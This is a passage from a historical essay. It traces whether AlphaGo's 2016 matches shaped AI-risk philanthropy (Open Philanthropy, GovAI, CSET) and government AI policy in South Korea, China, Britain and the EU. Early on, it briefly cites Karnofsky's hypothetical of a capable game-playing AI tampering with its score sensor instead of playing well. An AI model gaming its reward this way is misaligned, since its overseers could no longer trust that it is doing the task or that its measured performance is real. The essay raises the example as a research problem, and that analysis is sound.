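In the first big funding decision after the Seoul match, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He committed senior staff time more than money. He saw few grants that were ready to make, and warned that it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy gave large amounts.

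Open Philanthropy chose causes by how important and neglected they were and whether a donor could do anything useful about them. Karnofsky had long believed that AI risk was important and neglected, and his main doubt was whether a donor could help. He changed his mind partly because he now saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and partly because researchers had described technical problems that people could already work on. AlphaGo could have influenced the first reason but hardly the second. As an example of such a technical problem, he suggested that a much more capable system like DeepMind's Atari player might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports its score instead of playing well.

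He also wanted more institutions to work on policy. People with policy expertise would imagine different ways transformative AI might arrive, work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond to each, and look for early signs of them. They could begin with existing problems such as the misuse of surveillance and drones.

But Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably do harm, by slowing down useful systems that posed little risk or by driving research underground or abroad. Paying people to discuss misuse could increase the danger, because they would have an incentive to attract attention to their subject. He still favoured funding policy analysts, because AI risk had received so much publicity that premature regulation was "already a live risk". He thought careful analysts would be worth having even if they only argued against regulation for the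 foreseeable future.

On this reasoning, publicity played a part in the policy turn, but Karnofsky did not say which publicity he meant. By then, Musk and Stephen Hawking had been warning about AI for more than a year, and the coverage of AlphaGo was two months old. If the match affected his view of policy, it may have been by making clumsy regulation seem more likely.

The timing also makes some influence from AlphaGo possible. Karnofsky wrote that his team had been consulting AI researchers, including likely critics, for "the last couple of months", which means the consultation began at about the time of the Seoul match. The team had asked for 35 conversations and held 25. However, the purpose was to get comments on plans and views that Open Philanthropy already had, and AI risk had been one of its priorities for a year.

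### The policy grants of 2016 to 2018

The yearly counts below come from *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, in which Open Philanthropy later listed all the grants it had made at least partly for AI governance, with a rough guess at how much of each went to that purpose.

| Year | Grants partly for governance | Grants over 90% for governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 |
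| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 |

The only 2016 grant that was almost entirely for governance supported Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued with Yudkowsky about how AI would advance. The law school at the University of California, Los Angeles, received $1,536,222 in May 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, Edward Parson and Richard Re would use the money to hire two fellows for three years and hold meetings on the governance of advanced AI. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totalling $299,320, for Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. They covered two research assistants and part of the cost of moving Dafoe to Oxford, where FHI would host him for a year. When he stayed on, Open Philanthropy recommended another £323,646 (about $430,000) for Oxford in 2018.

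These grants were small next to Open Philanthropy's general support for organisations that did some policy work. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at FHI, reported in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) that Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Open Philanthropy guessed that less than 35% of each grant supported governance. It guessed that between 35% and 90% of its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 did so. Even the low end of that range is about $10 million, far more than UCLA and Yale received. But its definition of governance includes the rules and institutions of companies, so much of this money may have had little to do with governments.

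Open Philanthropy was cautious about policy grants because policy work can easily backfire. It illustrated this with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. A donor would need to spend twice as much on grants like the second for the same expected benefit. Open Philanthropy met this problem more often in governance than in technical research. For example, it did not know whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce the danger or merely move AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

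This helps to explain the long delay, which is a problem for the prior-argument explanation. A donor could have accepted everything that Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom wrote between 2009 and 2014 and still doubted that paying for policy work would help.

### The growth of GovAI

The Oxford group now known as GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, probably formed in stages. GovAI dates its work from 2016, Sandberg puts the launch of FHI's Governance of AI Program in 2017, when Dafoe joined the institute, and the group began calling itself a centre in 2018. Kumar writes that Carrick Flynn was already helping Dafoe set up a research group on the global politics of AI in 2016, and describes the later programme as the main one to have grown out of the centre that FLI funded in July 2015.

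That 2015 centre also produced the first policy papers after the match. In April 2016, weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat, Bostrom finished a paper on whether AI developers should share their research openly, and Toby Ord drafted one on lessons from the atomic bomb. Bostrom's paper covered topics that the centre had already promised to study in its 2015 grant application. Participants at a workshop in May 2016 discussed developing AGI through an international project like the space station, an idea from *Superintelligence*. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, also at FHI, was drafting a paper on the strategic importance of "warning shots", or alarming events, although the short description of the draft does not mention Go.

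Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* in 2016. They asked how the arrival of superintelligence would differ from other policy problems, and which considerations should therefore get extra weight. They addressed the paper to states, AI companies, investors and campaigning organisations. By 2018 it had reached version 4.3 and been retitled *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. Bostrom had already worked on superintelligence, but AlphaGo may have helped bring in Dafoe, who approached him after DeepMind revealed the program.

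*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in February 2018, marked the largest change of subject because it dealt with deliberate misuse rather than a superintelligence that escapes control. Miles Brundage led a large group of authors, who developed it from a 2017 workshop. The report surveyed ways people could use AI to threaten security and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and limit such attacks. According to GovAI, more than 50 news outlets covered it. Karnofsky had called for work on misuse in 2016, and Bostrom's 2015 plan had already mentioned "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments, so the report was more a change of emphasis than a new idea.

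Two other publications from 2018 defined the field's subjects more clearly. Jeffrey Ding studied China's AI strategy and devised an index for comparing countries' AI potential. Dafoe's *AI Governance* set out the research agenda, which he first drafted in July 2017 and developed into a full first version by August 2018. Sandberg wrote that with the agenda, the field had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI".

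The field was still very small. GovAI counted only five full-time researchers in its report on 2018, so the dozen or so people Dafoe mentioned to Wiblin and Harris probably included affiliates from other universities. Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, told FLI that the group did not yet have solid enough policy recommendations for the near term.

FLI gave Dafoe's programme another $276,000 for work on four topics. According to Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), these were Chinese AI research and policy thinking, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify agreements on AI, and properties of AI systems that might affect states' strategies. Verification had been one of the main difficulties in Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 abstract, seven years before the grant.

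### Georgetown's $55 million centre

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University in Washington $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that would first concentrate on AI and security. Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* confirms the sum. The grant became public on 28 February, when Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated it, published *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019). The Oxford–Cambridge centre had received $1.5 million for up to three years, or at least $500,000 a year. CSET would receive an average of $11 million a year, up to 22 times as much.

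The staff had different backgrounds from FHI's philosophers and mathematicians. Jason Matheny, the director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. William Hannas had analysed Chinese science for the CIA, and others had worked at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Some staff still had links to the older groups. Sandberg calls Matheny an FHI alumnus. Helen Toner, who became director of strategy, had investigated the UCLA grant for Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI.

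Open Philanthropy argued for the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, saying that demands for government action would become more frequent if AI kept improving quickly, and that officials would need good advice. It drew on *Technology Roulette*, a report in which Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argued that national security officials tend to confuse technological superiority with safety. Superiority does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which come from a whole system rather than any one part. His example was the First World War. Open Philanthropy feared that the pursuit of superiority in AI could cause an arms race or tempt a state to strike first.

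This is close to the 2013 race model, but the people using it now knew which officials to contact. The old worry about regulation also remained, and Open Philanthropy listed among the grant's risks that CSET might draw attention to AI and security and so bring on regulation too early. In its write-up, Open Philanthropy justified the centre by citing continuing progress in AI and gave no milestone as a reason.

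### Dates and delays

The main decisions fall on both sides of 27 January 2016, when AlphaGo became public.

| Date | Decision | Sum | Purpose | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Musk funds FLI's programme | $10 million | Mostly technical research, some policy | Before |
| March 2015 | Open Philanthropy names AI risk a priority cause | None | Both | Before |
| July 2015 | FLI funds the Oxford–Cambridge centre | $1.5 million | Mainly policy | Before |
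| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust funds the Cambridge-based centre | £10 million | Broad, including policy | Before |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority | Mainly staff time | Both | After |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy funds OpenAI | $30 million | 35–90% governance | After |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy funds UCLA | $1,536,222 | Policy | After |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy funds Dafoe at Yale | $299,320 | Policy | After |
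| 2018 | Open Philanthropy funds Dafoe at Oxford | £323,646 | Policy | After |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy funds FHI | £13.3 million | Under 35% governance | After |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy funds CSET | $55 million | Policy | After |

Any test of AlphaGo's effect has to allow for the time that grants take. FLI took almost six months to go from Musk's pledge to its awards, and GiveWell thought even that was rushed. Open Philanthropy promised its share around May, attended the final panel in late June and published its reasons in August. Setting up a centre took longer. Sandberg dates the start of the FLI-funded centre to 2016, when Cambridge was still setting up the Leverhulme centre. The UCLA grant came about a year after Open Philanthropy's decision of May 2016.

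If the Seoul match had persuaded a donor to fund policy work, the first awards would therefore probably have come between late 2016 and mid-2017. The grants to OpenAI, UCLA and Yale fit that timing, but they fit equally well with Open Philanthropy carrying out a plan it had been forming since 2015. The earlier rows fit less well with AlphaGo as the trigger, since we would then expect little policy money before it. The Leverhulme grant was worth about $15 million at the exchange rate of the time, several times as much as the UCLA, Yale and Oxford policy grants combined.

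Yearly spending shows no sharp turn in 2016 either. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that organisations doing technical or other work explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. Spending nearly doubled in the year before AlphaGo became public, then doubled again the next year. Spending on AI strategy grew by only about 20% in 2016, though that figure depends on a rough sorting of projects into categories.

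In the same estimates, part of the growth in 2016 came from Musk's pledge of January 2015, though it could easily be mistaken for a response to the AlphaGo match. University offices take months to release a grant, so the estimates assume that FLI's winners spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016. Slow growth in strategy budgets that year also does not prove that AlphaGo had no effect, because most of any money it inspired would have arrived later. AI Impacts blamed the slow growth on the lack of a clear route into non-technical work, which is close to Carrick Flynn's complaint about the field.

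The Future of Life Institute's own giving did not obviously shift towards policy. In 2018 it awarded $2 million of Musk's money to ten projects, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). If the $276,000 for Dafoe came from that round, his programme received about 14% of it, compared with 21% for the Oxford–Cambridge centre in 2015.

Total awards began to rise in 2015, then rose more steeply in 2017 and again in 2019. Most of the increase came from one donor, Open Philanthropy, so it is hard to call this a trend. Open Philanthropy says its yearly spending on governance varied greatly with staff time and the opportunities staff found. The prior-argument explanation predicts this pattern, in which funding depends on donors' wealth and available staff. AlphaGo could have influenced the 2017 increase, but it is hard to connect a match in March 2016 with a think tank funded almost three years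 later.

### Donors' motives

A grant's date shows when the donor was ready to pay, but not why. The published explanations for the UCLA and Yale grants are only a few sentences long and do little more than place the grants within Open Philanthropy's work on advanced AI. A programme officer who had been excited or alarmed by AlphaGo would have had no reason to mention it in them.

Open Philanthropy has cited an example from 1991 as the inspiration for its governance grants. As the Soviet Union fell apart, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who soon introduced a law to help former Soviet states secure or dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. A foundation that hopes to repeat this needs experts who have a report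 ready before the crisis, like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. That is a reason to fund policy research early, regardless of AlphaGo's results. But Open Philanthropy published this account years after its first governance grants, and the example that inspired them is not necessarily what prompted them.

The sums are also a poor measure of how much work followed. Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to hire and later stopped FHI from hiring at all, so much of the £13.3 million remained unspent, according to Sandberg.

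Even if the donors had settled on policy before they heard of AlphaGo, the program may also have affected the grants through the people who received them. Karnofsky complained in 2016 that few projects were ready for funding. Dafoe soon had one, and he says AlphaGo's success made him start earlier than he had planned. Between 2017 and 2018, Open Philanthropy and FLI gave about $1 million for his work at Yale and Oxford.

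## Government records in South Korea and China

Donors had mostly settled their priorities before they heard of AlphaGo, but the governments of South Korea and China could have reacted quite differently. If AlphaGo changed any state's policy, it was probably one of theirs, because Go has a long tradition in both countries and both saw a national champion lose.

AlphaGo might have started a policy that nobody was preparing, sped up or enlarged one already under way, or merely given politicians a good story for an announcement they would have made anyway. AlphaGo was a trigger if it started or sped up a policy, though bringing an announcement forward by four weeks is a small effect.

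### Park Geun-hye's trillion won

AlphaGo won its last game against Lee Sedol on Tuesday, 15 March 2016. That Thursday, President Park Geun-hye met officials and specialists in AI and software, and her government said it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on the country's AI industry by 2020. According to Herald K's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*, the meeting was hastily arranged. Park said AlphaGo had been a wake-up call about emerging technologies and asked for faster innovation to create new industries and jobs.

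Samsung, LG, Hyundai, Naver, SK Telecom and KT agreed to join a new research centre. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the science ministry promised to support the centre's core projects once the companies had set it up. Park also announced a council of about 20 officials and outside experts, which she would chair, to overhaul the country's research and development. The day before, the Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *The AlphaGo shock* had called for a long-term plan and blamed Korea's weakness in AI on an economy built around hardware such as memory chips.

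South Korea's head of state explicitly connected the Go match with the country's AI policy. The government announced the five-year programme two days after the match, but officials had started work on it earlier.

### Korean preparations before the match

On 14 March, with one game left, China News Service's *AlphaGo获胜影响大 韩新设专门小组总管人工智能* (2016) relayed Korean reports that the science ministry had set up a team for the AI industry. Its members, four civil servants and a researcher from the state electronics institute ETRI, had started work the previous week, before or during the first games. The ministry was planning the research centre and a programme for an "intelligent information society", and intended to publish the whole package in April. A senior official said that AlphaGo's impact had made the government think hard about AI policy, and promised a lot of money and staff.

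Park's announcement therefore seems to have come a few weeks early. The official's remark suggests the match may also have made the package larger, though proving that would require a draft budget from February.

*인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언* (Kim, 2016), a survey of AI policy by an ETRI researcher, gives a good picture of Korean thinking just before the match. Kim submitted it on 15 February, and the journal accepted it on 7 March, two days before the first game. The introduction mentions AlphaGo as an example of Google's progress, but Kim's argument rested on what other governments were doing. Japan had declared 2016 its first year of AI and was raising public research spending from about $75 million to $170 million a year. Park's trillion won came to about the same amount per year, so Japan had made a similar commitment before the Seoul match.

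Korea already had AI programmes. In 2013 it began Exobrain, a ten-year project to build software that could answer questions and advise professionals such as doctors and lawyers. The planned budget was 107 billion won, a quarter of it from companies. Deep View, which began in 2014, was meant to analyse images of cities and give early warning of disasters. But the science ministry spent only 38 billion won on AI in 2015, in projects that averaged less than 200 million won each, and it wanted quick results. Kim doubted that such small projects achieved much. Eighteen of ETRI's own experts estimated that Korean AI was at 66.3% of the world's best level and 4.4 years behind it.

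Kim wanted an office under the president to direct AI policy, long-term flagship research projects, and a computing platform for small firms that could not afford their own. A month later, Park had a council that she chaired, and the government had promised a flagship project. This fits Kingdon's model well, though it doesn't mean that her staff had read Kim.

An influence from AlphaGo's earlier games is harder to rule out. *AlphaGo의 인공지능* (Kim, An and Chu, 2016), a February report paid for by the science ministry's fund, explained the victory over Fan Hui. Experts close to the ministry were therefore studying AlphaGo weeks before the Seoul match. The January news could have encouraged officials to set up the AI team, though it could not have affected Exobrain or Deep View.

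### How much of the money was new

Later in 2016, in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, Lee Dong-wook of the state's institute for science and technology planning compared the promised trillion won with existing budgets. Lee projected government research spending from its 2016 level to 2020. The amounts below are in billions of won.

| Research area | 2016 | Projected total, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI, such as language, vision and reasoning | 45.2 | 292.2 |
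| Machine learning, as part of core AI | 2.9 | 18.9 |
| Supporting technology, such as fast computers | 9.5 | 55.8 |
| Foundations, such as brain science and brain-like chips | 60.1 | 332.8 |
| Unclassified | 20.5 | 63.3 |
| Whole budget | 135.2 | 744.1 |

By this calculation, the government was already on course to spend about three-quarters of the trillion won, leaving about 260 billion won of new money over five years. Brain science took up more than a third of the existing budget. Machine learning, the field that had produced AlphaGo, got about 2%, although the experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed considered it the most important of the core technologies.

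The announcement also led ministries and companies to compete for funds, and some applicants presented old projects as AI work. In August, Park's new council chose AI as one of five fields for future growth and approved a project worth 768 billion won, some of which may overlap with the March programme. The government's commitment to AI grew during 2016, but the headline figure from March exaggerates how much the match added.

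In May of the same year, a committee under the prime minister also added the "intelligence information industry" to the government's strategic industries and planned to use AI at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, according to ETNews. The research centre opened in October and a long-term plan came out in December, according to a list of national strategies by SPRi, the software policy institute.

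Not all Korean observers were impressed. The economist Park Dae-keun told the NZ Herald that AI investment had become "a popular government catchphrase" after the match, and that the government had paid it little attention before. His criticism is unfair to the officials who had been running Exobrain for three years, but probably right about politicians. Analysts in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* thought Korea would struggle to keep up with China and the United States despite the excitement.

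AlphaGo has remained useful to Korean officials. A speech printed in the Government of Korea's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) presents the win over Lee Sedol as perhaps "just the beginning" of AI. In August 2026, Lee gave an interview to promote a conference that the science ministry was co-hosting. Yeon (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람*, reports that he described himself as the first person to lose his job to AI. He discussed his 2019 retirement and his regret at having prepared so little for AlphaGo, treating the match as a lesson about work rather than the origin of a policy.

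Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* that Korea plans to spend 9.4 trillion won on AI in 2027, over nine times what Park promised for five years. Much else has happened in AI since 2016, so it would be rash to credit much of the increase to a Go match. For 2016 itself, the records support the modest conclusion that AlphaGo brought forward an announcement, probably enlarged it, and got the president personally involved in a policy her officials were already preparing.

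### China's "Sputnik moment"

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, popularized the comparison between AlphaGo and Sputnik in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and alarmed Americans responded by spending far more on science and space. Lee writes that AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie in May 2017 and its earlier match in Seoul started an AI craze in China, and that the central government published a national plan less than two months after Ke's last game.

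Others had used the phrase "Sputnik moment" before him. On 20 July 2017, the day China released the plan, the New York Times reported the views of two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. Quartz's summary of their claim was cautious, saying that the Go defeats "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) gives a much stronger version, in which the professors call AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Both versions come from the same Times article, so they are one piece of testimony from two unnamed people. The professors were well placed to know, but like many advisers they may have overestimated how much a dramatic event influenced the people they advised.

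It also matters which match they meant. Ding connects the remark with Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016, sixteen months before the plan, which would have left time for a new policy. Kai-Fu Lee's version gives Ke Jie's defeat a larger part. But the State Council, China's cabinet, completed the plan on 8 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), about six weeks after Ke's last game in Wuzhen. That match gave the plan excellent publicity, but it came far too late to start a plan that covers everything from chips and school courses to courts and city transport, and in which many ministries had an interest.

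### Chinese AI policy from 2015 to 2017

Ding called it a myth that Chinese AI planning began with the July 2017 plan. Most of the following sequence comes from his list of earlier policies and another in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | The head of the search company Baidu proposes "China Brain", a national AI project |
| May 2015 | The State Council issues Made in China 2025, which covers robotics and smart manufacturing |
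| July 2015 | The State Council issues the Internet Plus plan, which includes AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three agencies issue a robotics plan for the years to 2020 |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year plan for Internet Plus and AI |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 scientific megaprojects, without one for AI |
| Late 2016 | A five-year plan for strategic industries lists AI sixth among 69 tasks |
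| February 2017 | The government adds "AI 2.0" as a sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the national AI plan |

Baidu made its proposal a year before the Seoul match. According to Kim, the company wanted the state to bring scattered researchers and data together for work on driverless cars, data analysis, and robots for civilian and military use. In July 2015, the Internet Plus plan made AI part of national industrial policy. The three-year AI plan of May 2016 continued from Internet Plus, though it could be mistaken for a response to Lee Sedol's defeat two months earlier.

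The megaprojects are better evidence about AlphaGo's effect, because they brought substantial funding. AI was not on the list of July 2016, four months after the match, as it should have been if the match had made officials reconsider immediately. The government added AI 2.0, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering had proposed, only in February 2017. A delayed reaction to AlphaGo may have raised AI's standing in those seven months, but so may the American government's AI research strategy, published in October 2016. Ding found evidence that Chinese planners paid particular attention to American strategy. The plan's opening pages don't mention Go, but they cite the efforts of other developed countries as a reason for China to act.

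Much of the later plan's content also came from AI 2.0, whose themes included learning from very large data sets, combining text with images and sound, coordinating swarms of machines, and joining human and machine intelligence. This list is probably broader than a government would have chosen if it only wanted its own AlphaGo.

### Planners, ministries and companies

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) is an analysis of the plan by its translators, published with their translation. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the plan a legacy of central planning and compared Chinese policymaking to a pyramid of champagne glasses. At the top is what the leadership sees as the main problem of the period, which in 2017 was the gap between people's material needs and the country's productivity. Smaller problems flow down from it, and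 officials write plans to solve each one. China had looked to science and technology for such solutions since Deng Xiaoping's time, so AI fit an existing approach.

Creemers also said the plan was not a moonshot, because it had no single clear goal. He compared it to a list for Santa Claus and thought some phrases were there only to please parts of the bureaucracy. This fits poorly with the Sputnik comparison, because a frightened government would be more likely to pick one target and race for it. But Creemers warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, since officials had spent real political capital on it and would commit considerable resources to it.

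In the same analysis, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster considered who stood to gain from the plan. They thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, had driven it. They noted that the plan connected AI with nearly every other important science programme. It also gave the ministry a new office to promote AI. New America emphasised companies instead. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had invested in AI well before 2017, and when the government named its first "national team" of AI companies that November, it assigned them projects they were already working on.

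AlphaGo may still have mattered in China. A ministry looking for money could use the match to persuade its superiors, and Ding called Lee Sedol's defeat "one turning point" in China's view of AI. He rejected a claim about where the planning began, but its pace could still have changed later. Most plausibly, AlphaGo helped speed up and raise the status of policies that Chinese officials and companies had begun in 2015. The evidence for this is weaker than in Korea, where the president publicly gave the match as a reason.

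### AlphaGo and Chinese military writers

In *Battlefield Singularity*, published in November 2017, Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese armed forces, studied the Chinese military's writings on AI. She found that the military had held seminars on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and that influential strategists thought the match showed AI could eventually play a large part in command decisions. The match was more directly relevant to command decisions than to industrial policy, because AlphaGo had planned ahead against an opponent and chosen moves that experts misjudged.

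The comparison between Go and war has limits. Go players see the whole board and obey the same rules, while a commander has to act on incomplete and sometimes false reports. AlphaGo could also practise on millions of games, but a military program cannot train on millions of real wars. Simulated wars might help, but only if they resemble the next real one.

The July 2017 plan included AI support for command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment. This followed an existing strategy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations, so AlphaGo did not create that policy either. In her part of the translators' analysis, Kania expected the military to use civilian advances but doubted that the transfer would be straightforward. According to New America, three military organisations joined the office that carried out the plan. Their participation shows the military's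 interest, but AlphaGo may have influenced officers' discussions more than military purchases.

### Industry, security and safety

Both governments wanted AI mainly for economic growth. Park spoke of new industries and jobs when youth unemployment in Korea had just reached a record 12.5%. The Chinese plan set targets for the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Ding calculated that the first target required roughly tenfold growth in three years, and considered economic benefit the main immediate reason for China's interest.

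Security came next in China. Besides its military uses, the State Council wanted AI for surveillance, policing and the early detection of unrest, and called its role in maintaining social stability "irreplaceable". South Korea's plans for 2019 to 2021 included using machine learning against cyberterrorism, but its 2016 programme focused much more on industry.

Safety got far less attention. Lee Dong-wook's study has no budget category for it, and his recommendations address it only by calling for a forum on regulation, ethics, responsibility and data sharing. Kim was concerned with privacy and with rules that might hold back new products. These subjects have little to do with the catastrophes that worried Bostrom.

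The Chinese plan covers safety in more detail than its reputation suggests. The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and aimed to establish the first laws, ethical standards and means of assessing AI security by 2025. It called for research on legal liability, ways to trace responsibility for a system's actions, and tests of how risky and interpretable a system was. Officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of these clauses may be as much about protecting the state as about preventing accidents.

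One clause of the plan proposes international work on "robot alienation and safety supervision", in DigiChina's translation. The plan doesn't explain the phrase, which may refer to machines that escape human control. The State Council's stated aim was a "first-mover advantage", but the safety clauses don't discuss the kind of race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled in 2013.

Ideas from the AI-risk groups reached some people in China. Ding described a 2017 book from Tencent's research institute that included a chapter on the principles from FLI's Asilomar conference that January. The book called for strong regulation and "controlling spells" for AI, though other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk. These ideas spread through the conference and the company's researchers, and AlphaGo played no documented part.

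The Chinese plan gave the AI-risk groups more to study, and Ding's report was one result. He thanked Dafoe, Brundage, Flynn, Toner and Muehlhauser for their comments. China scored 17 out of 100 on his index and the United States scored 33. By the logic of the 2013 race model, a determined attempt to close that gap is bad for safety. If AlphaGo did speed up China's programme, it also made the old worry about races more urgent for researchers in Oxford, including those whose views the match itself had not changed.

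## Government records in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Park Geun-hye promised a large sum for AI two days after the Seoul match. No Western leader did the same, but a committee of British MPs opened an inquiry into AI a week after Lee Sedol's last game, and the White House announced a series of AI workshops six weeks later. Judging only by these dates, AlphaGo seems the obvious cause of both.

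Mentions of AlphaGo in the long reports that ended both processes are weak evidence that it prompted them. People write such reports months after the decision to commission them, and they take some of their examples from witnesses, who have their own interests. The date of the decision to start each process is better evidence, though it is more useful for ruling AlphaGo out as a cause than for establishing it as one, since a decision made after January 2016 might have had many other causes.

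### The European Parliament's robotics file

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015, a year before the Go result became public. On 16 February 2017 the Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to propose civil-law rules for robots. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, cites a May 2016 draft of the resolution with the file number 2015/2103(INL), whose first four digits are the year in which the Parliament opened the file.

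The resolution mainly concerned liability. If a robot learns from experience and then injures someone, it may be hard to say whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the owner is at fault. Members of the Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and, more controversially, a possible legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. They justified the work partly by citing robot sales, which had grown by an average of 17% a year from 2010 to 2014. Their introduction mentions Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Prague but not AlphaGo or ImageNet.

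The European Parliament's draft of May 2016 warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and, if people were unprepared, threaten their control over it and perhaps the survival of the species. The draft appeared about eleven weeks after the Seoul match, so AlphaGo could have influenced the warning, but so could Bostrom's book. The Parliament as a whole did not want to go that far, and the final resolution kept only a brief remark that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

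Another international process, on autonomous weapons, had begun even earlier. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) recounts that campaigners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013, and that states agreed late that year to discuss such weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. By November 2015 the British government's position was that existing humanitarian law was enough. Governments therefore had some experience of debating AI before they heard of AlphaGo, although the debate was about weapons that choose their own targets, not machines more intelligent than any human.

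Belfield, who works at CSER, argues that researchers and campaigners had the most influence early, while officials were still defining the subject. He thinks their activity in 2015 shaped the debate about safe and beneficial AI, and that governments later translated its terms into national principles and strategies. His chronology lists the Puerto Rico conference as a landmark and omits AlphaGo. But the community he describes is much larger than the AI-risk groups, and as a member he has some reason to rate its influence highly.

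### A question the British government couldn't answer

MPs said they opened the British inquiry because the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when they asked for one. But the inquiry began on 22 March 2016, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, and that timing makes it look more like a reaction to the match.

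The request was part of an exercise called an evidence check. According to Gold, of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the committee chose several areas of policy, asked ministers to set out the evidence for what they were doing, and put the answers online for experts and the public to criticise. The MPs had copied the idea from another committee. Their forum was open by 6 January 2016, when the trade union Prospect reported on it in *Have your say on science policy*. The first four topics were healthcare innovation, smart meters, digital government and flexible working, with more to follow.

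By then the committee had asked for evidence on "a number of policy areas", its chair, Nicola Blackwood, told Utility Week. There were eventually nine. According to WiredGov's *Government not clear on smart meter benefits* (2016), ministers supplied no statement on two of them because nobody could identify a department in charge. AI was presumably one of the two.

The MPs' report does not give the date on which they asked about AI, so it is hard to tell whether AlphaGo prompted the request. If the request went out with the others around the new year, AlphaGo had nothing to do with it. If it went out in February, the news about Fan Hui might have put AI on the list. The match in Seoul may also have affected when the MPs launched the inquiry, since they were likely to get more attention a week after the final game. Still, they had a reason to investigate that did not depend on Go.

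The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also had older reasons for its inquiry. The background on the inquiry's web page, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, covers only British robotics policy between 2012 and 2015. The government had named robotics one of "Eight Great Technologies" in which Britain was supposed to lead the world. In March 2015 it promised a leadership council for the field but never set one up. The MPs were annoyed about this and devoted much of their report to it.

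Jobs were the first item in the inquiry's terms of reference, and MPs could have worried about them without AlphaGo, because the alarming estimates also predated it. In 2014 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. In November 2015 Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, suggested that as many as 15 million jobs could be at risk.

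### AlphaGo in the Commons report

The MPs named AlphaGo eleven times in the text of their report and twice in footnotes, but did not mention ImageNet. The word "superintelligent" occurs once, in a footnote, as part of the title of the 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek.

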